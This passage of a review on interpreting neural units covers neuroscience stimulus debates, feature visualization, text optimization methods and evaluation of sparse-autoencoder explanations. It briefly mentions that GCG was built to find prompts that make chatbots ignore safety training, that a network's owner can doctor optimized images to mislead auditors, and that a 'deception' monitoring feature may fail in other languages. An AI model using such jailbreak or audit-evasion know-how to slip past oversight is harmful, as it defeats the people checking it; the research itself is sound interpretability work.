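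What a unit ordinarily does also depends on the inputs it ordinarily gets. If 95 per cent of the values of $x$ were above 0.9, $f$ would be active nearly all the time. An optimized image doesn't show how often the unit gets each input, which features suppress it, or which changes to the input leave its response the same. Neuroscientists were arguing about what strong responses leave out well before network researchers were, starting with the choice of neurons.

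### Neurons that an electrode misses

A physiologist with a single electrode usually finds a neuron by listening for its spikes, which favours neurons that spike a lot. In 2005 Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that this had distorted the standard picture of V1. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005), a review that Olshausen co-wrote, summarizes the argument. Estimates based on the brain's energy use put the average firing rate in primate cortex at around one spike per second. Many published studies report neurons that fire well above that rate even with no stimulus, so active neurons are probably overrepresented.

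In his lecture slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, Olshausen estimates the share of V1 neurons that recordings miss. Electrodes miss 5 to 10 per cent because their spikes are small, another 5 to 10 per cent because they seem unresponsive, and 50 to 60 per cent because they fire too rarely. Allowing for overlap, he considers 40 per cent a generous estimate of the share that physiologists have adequately sampled.

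The slides model firing rates with an exponential distribution. If the average rate is one spike per second and the experimenter notices only neurons that fire faster than this, they will notice $e^{-1}$, or 37 per cent, of the neurons. Those neurons average two spikes per second, so the bias doubles the estimated average rate.

The figure of 85 per cent in Olshausen's title comes from two estimates. Recordings had sampled only 40 per cent of V1 neurons, and models of V1 neurons explained only 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in their responses to natural movies. Multiplying these fractions gives 12 to 16 per cent, which leaves about 85 per cent of V1's function unexplained. The figure is rough because it rests on energy estimates, and because multiplying a fraction of neurons by a fraction of variance does not obviously give a fraction of "function".

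Two-photon imaging has since reduced the bias because it records many neurons in its field of view at once, so researchers don't have to search for them by ear. But researchers still choose which neurons to test, as Walker and colleagues did in the mouse, and the reliable, well-predicted neurons they favour are more likely than others to have a clear preferred stimulus.

### Natural and artificial stimuli

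Olshausen and Field also objected to the spots, bars and gratings that physiologists mostly used as stimuli. Physiologists chose these either because they suit the mathematics of weighted sums or because they fit existing ideas of what a neuron should respond to. Experimenters have to select stimuli because they can't test every image. Olshausen points out that an 8-by-8 pixel patch with 64 levels of grey has $2^{384}$ versions, more than $10^{100}$. He and Field thought that the important nonlinear behaviour was most likely to appear with the kind of scenes an animal meets.

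In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* printed two opposing articles on this point. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that natural stimuli are "vital" for understanding sensory processing, because most current ideas about it came from simple stimuli that vary in only a few chosen properties. They had some evidence that the difference matters. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005), in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, used each cortical neuron's responses to natural images to identify the features it represented, then measured its sensitivity to those features in natural images and in random patterns. Complex cells were markedly more sensitive to their features in natural images, while simple cells were not. So knowing a complex cell's best feature isn't enough to predict how strongly the cell will respond to it, because the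 response also depends on the rest of the image.

Rust and Movshon (2005) replied in *In praise of artifice* that natural images should be used to test models, not to build them. Their main reason is that the parts of a natural image are correlated in ways that nobody fully understands. If dark patches in photographs usually lie next to bright ones, a neuron that responds only to the dark patch will seem to respond to the bright one as well. Separating the two requires assumptions about what the neuron computes, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. An experimenter who draws the stimuli can show one patch without the other.

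They also appealed to history. By 2005 physiologists had extended the standard models of simple and complex cells in five ways:

- additional filters
- controls that adjust a cell's sensitivity to the light, the contrast and the timing of the stimulus
- adaptation to contrast
- suppression by whatever lies outside the receptive field
- a more realistic account of how spikes arise

All of these came from experiments with synthetic stimuli, and Rust and Movshon knew of no response to a natural image that the extended model could not capture. That claim is weaker than it sounds because, as they concede, nobody could yet fit the whole model to an individual cell, so it had not been tested in a way that could show it was wrong.

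The measurements available at the time gave some support to each side. Carandini and colleagues report that conventional models accounted for about 40 per cent of the explainable variance (the variance not due to noise) in V1 responses during simulated natural vision. The figure for V4, from unpublished work, was about 10 per cent. A receptive field estimated from one class of stimuli also predicted responses to that class better than responses to other classes. A description of a neuron therefore depends partly on the stimuli used to obtain it, whether gratings or photographs.

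The dispute continues. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* calls simple stimulus sets inadequate for identifying the key properties of visual responses. By contrast, *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* argues that large databases of natural images may misrepresent basic visual phenomena such as masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see.

An optimized image such as an MEI is as artificial as a grating, but the digital twin used to generate it usually learned from responses to photographs. The inception loop therefore reverses the order that Rust and Movshon recommended, using natural images to build the model and synthetic ones to test it. This test is demanding, but it covers only the top of the neuron's response range. Checking the model's predictions of the much more common weak and moderate responses requires photographs that were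 not used to fit it.

### The peak and the flanks of a tuning curve

Even if an experimenter has found the true peak of a tuning curve, it may not be the stimulus about which the neuron conveys most. Suppose that a neuron's average spike count for a stimulus at distance $\theta$ from the peak is $r(\theta) = A e^{-\theta^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the curve, and that the counts vary as a Poisson distribution does. A standard measure of how well the counts distinguish $\theta$ from its near neighbours is the Fisher information, the squared slope divided by the variance:

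$$I(\theta) = \frac{r'(\theta)^2}{r(\theta)} = \frac{A\,\theta^2}{\sigma^4}\, e^{-\theta^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

At the peak the slope is zero, so $I$ is zero. Setting the derivative of $I$ to zero gives maxima at $\theta = \pm\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$.

| Distance from the peak, in widths | Spike count, as a share of the maximum | Fisher information, in units of $A/\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.22 |
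| 1 | 61% | 0.61 |
| 1.41 | 37% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.10 |

The tuning curve is steepest one width from the peak, but the noise keeps falling further out, so the best point for telling neighbouring stimuli apart is at 1.41 widths. Most neurons also fire a little for every stimulus, which moves the best point inward. With a baseline at 16 per cent of the peak, which is typical of V1, it is at about 1.25 widths. On this measure, a neuron distinguishes neighbouring stimuli best when it fires at around a third to a half of its maximum, and cannot distinguish them at its preferred stimulus.

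Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, showed that this is only half of the story. Fisher information concerns small differences, whereas an animal often has no idea which of many stimuli is present. They asked how much a response reduces that uncertainty. If eight orientations are equally likely, the uncertainty is three bits, and a spike count that leaves only two of them possible conveys two bits. Formally, the information in a response $r$ is

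$$i(r) = H[\Theta] - H[\Theta \mid r],$$

the uncertainty about the stimulus before the response minus the uncertainty after it. Averaging $i(r)$ over all the responses that a given stimulus evokes tells how well the neuron encodes that stimulus.

For a model neuron with a tuning width of 30 degrees and little noise, the best-encoded stimuli lay 37 degrees to either side of the peak. With four times as much noise, the best-encoded stimulus was the one at the peak. When noise is high, a middling firing rate is ambiguous because it may come from a weaker stimulus that happened to evoke more spikes than usual or a stronger one that happened to evoke fewer. A rate above the neuron's highest average can come only from stimuli that drive it hard. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* explains the same shift by the fact that the response at the peak differs most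 from background firing. Barlow's fifth dogma, that a high firing rate means high certainty, is thus roughly right for a noisy neuron considered by itself.

How noisy a real neuron is depends mostly on how many spikes it fires. Butts and Goldman used published measurements from V1, in which the average neuron fired 39 spikes at its preferred orientation. Such a neuron encodes its preferred orientation best. A neuron that fires three times as much best encodes orientations on the flanks of its tuning curve, though it encodes the preferred orientation almost as well. Counting spikes over a shorter time has the same effect as a lower firing rate.

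Pooling neurons works against the shift from flanks to peak because it averages out noise that the neurons do not share. Butts and Goldman modelled the four neurons that signal wind direction in crickets. For one neuron alone, the best-encoded direction had moved to the peak by three times the measured noise. When they calculated what that neuron added to the other three, the move took five times the measured noise. The best-encoded direction also depends on the task. If an animal only has to tell apart two directions a few degrees from each other, the flanks are best at any noise level, and if the directions are opposite, the peak is best.

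An MEI may show the stimulus that a neuron encodes best, or one at which small changes barely affect its response, and the image alone is not enough to tell which. The noise-based argument that a neuron encodes its peak stimulus best does not apply to artificial units, which have no noise.

### Face cells and objects that are not faces

A neuron's weak responses can also help explain its strong ones. Physiologists have mostly studied face cells with faces, reasonably assuming that the best stimulus is the informative one. In 2023 Kasper Vinken and colleagues recorded from neurons in and around macaque face patches while showing the monkeys hundreds of objects. The responses to non-face objects were graded and predicted how strongly each neuron preferred faces. They also gave information about the neurons' tuning that responses to faces did not. Colour and simple shape did not explain the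 relationship, but the features of networks trained on general object recognition did.

Vinken and colleagues concluded that a face cell is tuned to a direction in a general space of object properties. Its response rises along that direction, and faces happen to lie far along it. On this account, a face is the neuron's best stimulus in the same way that $x = 1$ is the best input for $g$. The neuron's response carries information about every object, and looking only at the strongest responses misses that.

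*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* tested this account by describing faces and other objects with the activations of a late layer of AlexNet. For each face cell, the researchers found the direction along which its response increased, once from its responses to faces and once from its responses to other objects. The two directions were uncorrelated, although they should agree if a cell has a single direction. The directions from objects consistently pointed towards faces, which would help to detect a face, while the directions from faces were more varied. The two lined up at first, but the direction for faces switched about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared.

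Vinken's account may therefore hold for the early response but not the later one, which makes it harder to describe a cell by a single preferred stimulus. The searches with image generators scored each picture by the cell's firing over a window that would include the switch, so the highest-scoring picture for a face cell may be a compromise between two kinds of tuning.

### Selective units and useful units

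Network researchers can go further than physiologists and ask whether a unit's preference matters to the network. A unit whose strongest images all show cats looks like a part that the network needs for recognizing cats. In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues tested that inference by removing units. They measured how selective each unit was for its favourite class with

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

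where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for that class and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They then silenced units and recorded the loss of accuracy. Selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage, so the units that are easiest to name were no more important than the ones that resist description.

Bolei Zhou and colleagues repeated the test the same year and agreed about overall accuracy. But they also found that removing one unit could greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes, and that selectivity did help to predict which classes would suffer and how much. With a thousand classes, a unit that matters a great deal to one of them hardly affects overall accuracy.

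Removing a unit from a trained network doesn't show whether the network needed selective units to learn its task. In 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training objective that either discouraged or encouraged selectivity. A ResNet-20 trained on small photographs lost no accuracy when they reduced its selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2 per cent when they brought it nearly to zero. In a ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

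These experiments concern average activations for classes, not peak activations. A unit that prefers a texture or curve matching no class would score low on $s$ and still have an informative optimized image. But the experiments do undermine the inference from "this unit responds most to cats" to "the network uses this unit to find cats". Supporting that inference requires intervening on the network, as Flovik did by weakening the tower feature.

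### Class images and photographs in Inception-V1

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a network processes images optimized to activate its units the way it processes photographs. They used Inception-V1 and images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They chose the last layer because each unit there is known to stand for one class. If the optimized image for "cat" shows what makes the network classify an image as a cat, it should activate largely the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

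1. They recorded the activations in each layer for photographs and for the optimized images.
2. For each layer, they measured how alike two sets of activations were with Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranking of the units from most to least active.
3. They set the scale so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average and two photographs of different classes score 0.
4. They placed the optimized images on this scale by comparing each with photographs of its own class.

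The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the network. There, the activations for an image optimized for the cat unit were about as similar to those for photographs of cats as the activations for a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose in the last third, as it must for the image to excite the cat unit. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

It would not be a serious problem if networks processed optimized and natural images differently only in the early layers. These layers detect edges, colours and textures, and an optimized image can use unusual ones without misleading anyone about how the network recognizes objects such as cats. Geirhos and colleagues accept this and base their argument mainly on the middle layers, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. They conclude that the optimized images do not explain how networks process natural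 input.

The experiment supports a somewhat narrower conclusion, that an image can strongly excite a unit by a route that photographs seldom take. The scale shows where an optimized image falls between the two kinds of photograph pair but not how far apart these are, and in many layers two photographs of cats may be only slightly more alike than photographs of a cat and a pizza. The experiment also covers only class units in one network and one way of making the images. People use feature visualization mostly on units in the middle of a network, where the path from the pixels is shorter and no label specifies what a unit should respond to. A method such as VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs, would probably score higher, though partly because it copies what the check measures.

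Geirhos and colleagues add that someone who controls a network can change what its optimized images show while leaving its behaviour on ordinary images almost the same. An auditor who did not train the network therefore can't rely on such images alone.

### What the extremes of a function determine

Geirhos and colleagues base the experiment on a mathematical argument about a function that maps images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to activations. They suppose activation maximization works perfectly, so a user knows exactly which images give the highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. The user must then predict the activation for other images.

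A user who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations can guess the midpoint for every image and never be wrong by more than half the range. The paper's first theorem is that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for every function there is another with the same extremes for which the rule does at least that badly. The second is that the user cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

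The functions $f$ and $g$ show how this happens. They have the same minimum at $x = 0$, which $f$ also reaches at many other inputs, and the same maximum at $x = 1$. At $x = 0.9$, $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 0.9, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.45 for one of them. Between 0.5 and 0.95, $g$ is nearer its maximum and $f$ is nearer its minimum, so no rule based only on the extremes can be right about both.

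Both $f$ and $g$ are rising, convex and made of straight pieces, and a small network could compute either. Knowing that a function has any one of these properties does not change the theorems' negative answer, and neither does knowing that it is a neural network trained in the usual way. If the user knows a low enough limit on how steeply the function can change, the weaker question about top or bottom becomes answerable. The theorems give full guarantees only for constant functions and for straight lines in one variable.

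It is surprising that this fails for a weighted sum of several inputs, since a simple cell's preferred stimulus is a picture of its weights. The failure comes from the permitted set $X$. When each input can be anything from 0 to 1, $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ both have their minimum of 0 at $(0, 0)$ and their maximum of 1 at $(1, 1)$, but at $(1, 0)$ the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. These limits push every input to one end of its range, so the best image shows only the sign of each weight. Under a limit on total contrast, which Erhan and colleagues used in 2009, the best input is about $(0.99, 0.11)$ for the first sum and $(0.11, 0.99)$ for the second, and the best image and its activation determine the whole function. No such remedy is known for units that are not weighted sums.

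### Where the peak is enough

Requiring a guarantee for every function in a class is a strict standard, and most other ways of studying a unit would fail it too. Someone who knows a unit's activation for a million photographs, and nothing else about the function, has no guarantee about its activation for the next one. Scientists work without such guarantees by assuming that a unit behaves fairly regularly, and then checking. In practice, one extra measurement is enough to tell $f$ from $g$, since at $x = 0.5$ $f$ gives 0 and $g$ gives 0.5.

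A random sample of ordinary inputs immediately distinguishes $f$ from $g$, but top-activating examples don't, because the strongest 1 per cent of inputs are the same for both units and activate both almost fully. Cammarata used a method similar to random sampling for one curve unit when he labelled images from its whole activation range, and no optimized image could have supplied the result. Top-activating examples can also mislead, as they do for some units in language models.

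Both sides in these disputes allow that the peak can be a starting point. Rust and Movshon divide discovery into two phases, and in the first the experimenter chooses stimuli mostly for their effectiveness. They thought physiologists had finished this phase in V1 but might have no other way to begin in higher areas. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. The work on curve detectors began with optimized images, which suggested the idea, and went on to tests that could have refuted it.

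Some units, such as $f$, are silent unless the input is close to the best one, so a picture of that input describes nearly everything they respond to. The proportion of neurons like this is uncertain. Fewer than a fifth of the V4 neurons modelled in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* were sparse in this way. But if Olshausen and Field are right, electrodes tend to miss neurons that seldom fire. Some of those would probably be sparse, so physiologists may have been least likely to find the neurons that a preferred stimulus describes best.

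Sparse autoencoders are trained to favour network features that are usually off. This makes a feature's strongest response a better summary of what it ordinarily does, but not a complete one, because the feature can still respond to unrelated things.

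## Searching for the strongest input when the input is text

Gradient ascent on an image takes many small steps, and each step leaves a valid image because a pixel can take any value in its range. Text can't be changed in small steps, because a language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and the rest of the network works on these embeddings. A computer can calculate the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to the embeddings, just as it does for pixels, but a step along that gradient leads to an embedding that belongs to no token. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) contrasts a pixel, which can change gradually from green to red, with the words "green" and "red", which have nothing sensible between them.

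### Mixing words

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried several ways to find the text that most excites a unit in Imaginet, a small network trained on about 566,000 image captions. One half of the network predicts the next word of a caption, and the other half predicts visual features of the scene. They first ran gradient ascent directly on the embeddings. The average cosine similarity between an optimized embedding and the nearest real word was only 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Replacing each embedding with the nearest word therefore gave a text quite different from the input that had excited the unit.

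One method lets each position in the text hold a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary. The search adjusts the weights in each mixture, which are positive and add up to 1. By the end, nearly all the weight has to be on one word. The Gumbel-softmax trick achieves this by adding random noise to the logarithms of the weights, dividing by a number called the temperature, and converting the results back into weights that add up to 1. Without the noise, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 at a temperature of 0.5, and at 0.1 the first word has 99 per cent of the weight. The search starts at a high temperature and lowers it slowly.

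This was the only one of their variants that beat a search through the captions. For one visual unit, the best five-word sequence in the captions, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", had an activation of 48.44, while the optimized sequence, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.46. (The misspelling is in Imaginet's dictionary.) The optimized sequences for visual units rarely contained words such as "a" and "and", so the best captions contain these words only because captions usually do. Another unit, which helps predict the word "race", seemed to respond to horse racing based on the captions, but its optimized text also mentioned motorbikes.

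Bäuerle and Wexler had much less success with the same method on BERT, a larger language model that Google released in 2018. They started each search from one of the ten sentences in a large corpus that excited the unit most, so the unit's activation should have ended at least as high as it began, but it often ended lower. To find out why, they let the search change a single word, and checked every word in the vocabulary at that position. The best one was "hands", but the search had given it a very low weight early on. As the temperature fell, "hands" dropped out, leaving only three word fragments that barely excited the unit. Another unit responded strongly to "for" but weakly to the words with the most similar embeddings, so the gradient did not lead towards "for".

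### Swapping words under a fluency penalty

Later methods keep the text valid throughout the search and use the gradient only to guess which changes are worth trying. Andy Zou and colleagues developed the best-known of these, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), in 2023 to find prompts that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. GCG can also be used to search for text that strongly activates a unit.

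1. Start from a random text and run one backward pass. This gives, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, an estimate of how much the activation would change if that token went there.
2. At each position, keep the few hundred tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make a set of variants of the text, each with one token swapped for one of these.
4. Run every variant through the network, keep the one with the highest actual activation, and repeat.

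The result is usually gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a penalty for improbable text and maximized

$$f(t) - \lambda\, c(t), \qquad c(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The average $c(t)$, called the cross-entropy, is low for fluent text. The penalty does the job of an image prior, with a language model as the judge of what is natural. Since the best $\lambda$ varies from unit to unit, they kept eight texts at once, each with its own $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.

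The search ran for 300 rounds on eight texts of 12 tokens each, trying 32 variants of each text in each round. It tested 76,800 candidates in about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{56}$ possible texts of this length.

#### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron most closely, the fifth in layer 10 of the open language model Pythia-12B, and ran 60 searches on it. These are some of the texts they found.

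| Optimized text | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |

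Ordinary 12-token passages have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and few exceed 6, so the first three texts are within the normal range and the last two are not. The last text's activation is 2.79 higher than the first's, but its cross-entropy is 4.20 higher, so the first scores higher whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.66.

All five texts end with a phrase that introduces an example, and most of the other words seem to matter little. The unit also responds to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple", which a search through ordinary text would seldom turn up. Combined phrases such as "ie example" also activate the unit strongly. Thompson and colleagues suspect that the network detects "example" and "i.e." separately and that both feed into this unit.

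The searches were unreliable, however, as the highest activation they found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start. The description holds only above an activation of 5, where almost every text contained an example-related phrase. Many unrelated texts produced activations up to 5. Another unit, in layer 3, showed no clear pattern even at its highest activations.

#### Whether fluency helps

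Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, compared four search methods on 486 sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their own method builds several promising texts token by token, then improves them by swapping tokens. Its activation was higher than GCG's for 70.4 per cent of the features, and higher than that of the method of Thompson and colleagues for 78.6 per cent. The comparison ignores fluency, which puts the Thompson method at a disadvantage because much of its search goes to fluent variants.

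Cardoso and colleagues then tested whether the fluency penalty helped. On 50 mostly hard features, GCG reached lower activations when the penalty was stronger. Three raters also scored texts for 60 features from 1 to 5 on how clearly they showed the feature's pattern. Adding a mild penalty to GCG did not significantly change the ratings, but texts with higher activations tended to be rated higher (a correlation of 0.645). Gibberish can evidently be informative if it contains the right word. But the raters could see the feature's description and its strongest real examples, so they were judging whether a text matched a known pattern, which is probably easier than finding an unknown pattern in gibberish.

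### Why most researchers read real text instead

To find out what a unit in a language model does, most researchers run a large corpus through the model and read the examples that activate the unit most strongly. One pass over the corpus supplies examples for every unit, whereas each optimized text needs its own search. Cardoso and colleagues report 80 seconds per search, so one processor would take about 15 days to cover the roughly 16,000 features of a single autoencoder.

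Optimization also gains little if the text has to look ordinary. Thompson and colleagues tried to excite 350 random combinations of units in Pythia-12B, both by optimizing text and by scanning 100 million tokens of real text. Optimization found text that excited them more when any text was allowed. When they counted only optimized texts with a cross-entropy below 6, scanning did slightly better.

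### The interpretability illusion

Top-activating examples depend on the corpus, and Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and recorded the 768 numbers its last layer produced for each. They then read the sentences in each collection that activated unit 221 most strongly.

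| Collection | What the strongest sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages used for question answering | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | A character takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Anyone who used only one collection would have formed a clear but wrong idea of the unit. Other units also showed different patterns in different collections, with an average of 2.5 patterns per unit across the four. Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for units, but in only 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. For random directions, which combine all 768 units with arbitrary weights, they agreed on a pattern in 82 per cent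 of the sets. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore no evidence that a unit is special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. The four collections occupy regions of activation space distinct enough for a simple classifier to tell them apart. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten furthest in any direction are often neighbours and resemble one another whether or not the direction is meaningful. In another collection, the furthest sentences come from a different neighbourhood.

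Some directions have a stable meaning. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23 to 30 per cent of unit-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four. By chance, a steady trend would occur about 1.7 per cent of the time in one collection and hardly ever in all four. The researchers advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

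Sparse autoencoders have not removed the problem. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested features of Gemma-3-27B whose published labels a language model had written from top-activating examples. Karne chose features whose labels described meaning and that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features failed to activate up to four times as often on Serbian versions of the sentences as on reworded English, and up to 1.35 times as often on Serbian in Cyrillic script as on the same words in Latin script. This selection exaggerates the first figure but doesn't affect the comparison between the scripts. Someone monitoring a model with a feature labelled "deception" would not learn from the label that the feature might work less well in Serbian.

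### Reading the whole range

An autoencoder can have millions of features, so most autoencoder pipelines now have a language model write the explanations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, compared ways of choosing the examples the model sees. Explanations based only on the strongest examples were concise and specific but did not cover the rest of the feature's activity. Sampling evenly from ten levels of activation sometimes produced explanations too broad to be useful. Recent work often combines the two methods. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's non-zero range.

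A second language model then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activity on other text. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this kind of test in 2023 for GPT-2's neurons, and Paulo and colleagues added versions that need less compute.

| Score | What the second model receives | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The explanation and a text | The activation at every token |
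| Detection | The explanation and a text | Whether the feature is active anywhere in the text |
| Fuzzing | The explanation and a text with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens fit the explanation |

The choice of test texts matters as much as the choice of examples. Suppose a feature responds strongly to 20 texts about horses and weakly to 80 about other animals, and the explanation is "horses". The explanation gets a perfect score if the test includes only the strongest texts and random inactive ones. If the test includes all 100 active texts, the explanation matches only 20 per cent of them, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive texts) falls to 60 per cent.

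*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each explanation on up to 50 texts from all four quarters of the feature's activation range, 50 random inactive texts, and up to 50 harder inactive texts that activate a similar feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a second model predict each text's activation level, and measures how well the predictions match the true order.

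#### How good the explanations are

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median accuracy of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, where guessing would give about 0.5. When the second model predicted that a feature was active, it was right 85 per cent of the time, but it found only 64 per cent of the active cases. The paper attributes the misses to explanations that mainly reflect the strongest examples, often from one or a few languages, which is a milder form of Bolukbasi's illusion.

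The scores depend on the text. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of two models on four corpora. For Pythia-160M, a small model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, and the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. But individual features' scores varied so much that the ten best features on one random sample of a corpus overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. The choice of random sample accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in simulation scores on this model, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7 per cent. Rewording an explanation changed its simulation and detection scores much less. A high score for one feature on one sample is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is good.

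A score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests of GPT-2 features stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations. Most of the active examples were 17 tokens long with the strongest activation on the ninth, and the ninth token was almost never marked in the inactive ones. A rule that answers "yes" when the ninth token is marked, ignoring the explanation, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks, and if their positions in the inactive examples were random, the rule's accuracy drops to 0.880, which is not reliably better than the models'. The models rarely followed the shortcut in the few cases that could reveal it. But a score of 0.838 can't show that an explanation is informative when a rule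 that ignores it does as well or better.

Chen therefore tested explanations on ordinary web text cut at random points, and compared each with an explanation of a different feature. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 over 49 features with the right explanations, and 0.013 with the mismatched ones. The explanations clearly carry information about the features, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in activation.

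An accurate explanation of one feature may also fit others. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) reports that 101 features in one set of annotations share the explanation "plural nouns". It proposes a test in which the second model uses the explanation to tell texts that activate a feature from texts that activate the features that behave most like it.

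## How well optimized images help people predict a unit

Researchers score a written explanation of a language-model feature by checking whether a second model can predict the feature's activity from it. Optimized images are meant for people, so the equivalent test asks a person to make the prediction. The person looks at several images that excite a unit, then at two new photographs, and says which of the two excites the unit more. Guessing gives a score of 50 per cent. If someone knows the answer on a share $k$ of the trials and guesses on the rest, the expected score is

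$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1.$$

A person who knew the answer 64 per cent of the time and guessed between two options the rest of the time would score 82 per cent. Someone who knew it only 20 per cent of the time would score 60 per cent.

### Optimized images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first test of this kind on units in the middle of a network. The test used channels of InceptionV1 and optimized images made with the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine images that excited a channel strongly, and on the other, nine that excited it least. Between them were two ImageNet photographs, one from the top of the channel's range and one from the bottom. Participants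 chose the photograph they thought excited the channel more, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer.

In some trials the reference images were optimized, and in others they were ImageNet photographs, which the researchers included as a simple baseline. People made more accurate predictions with the photographs. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

| Reference images | Optimized | Photographs |
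|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment (10 people) | 82 ± 4% | 92 ± 2% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment (23 people) | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |
| One strongest image only, second experiment | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |

The last optimized score comes from the paper's abstract; the body gives 64 per cent. People scored close to chance without reference images, so the optimized images did help. But the score with optimized images fell by ten points from the first experiment to the second, while the score with photographs hardly changed, so 82 per cent is probably a little high.

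People were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner. The advantage held in most layers, from those that respond to stripes and colours to those that respond to parts of objects. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than people who didn't. Picking channels at random, rather than using ones that looked especially easy to interpret, also made little difference, which weakens the suspicion that published examples are clear because they were carefully selected.

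Participants disagreed about how intuitive the optimized images were, and a few called them exhausting to look at. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when participants chose the right photograph.

The photographs may have had an unfair advantage over the optimized images, since participants had to judge photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural inputs. This is a good reply for anyone who wants to know what a classifier does with ordinary pictures, but it is weaker for someone looking for an input that no collection contains, where an optimized image should be most useful.

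### Covering part of a photograph

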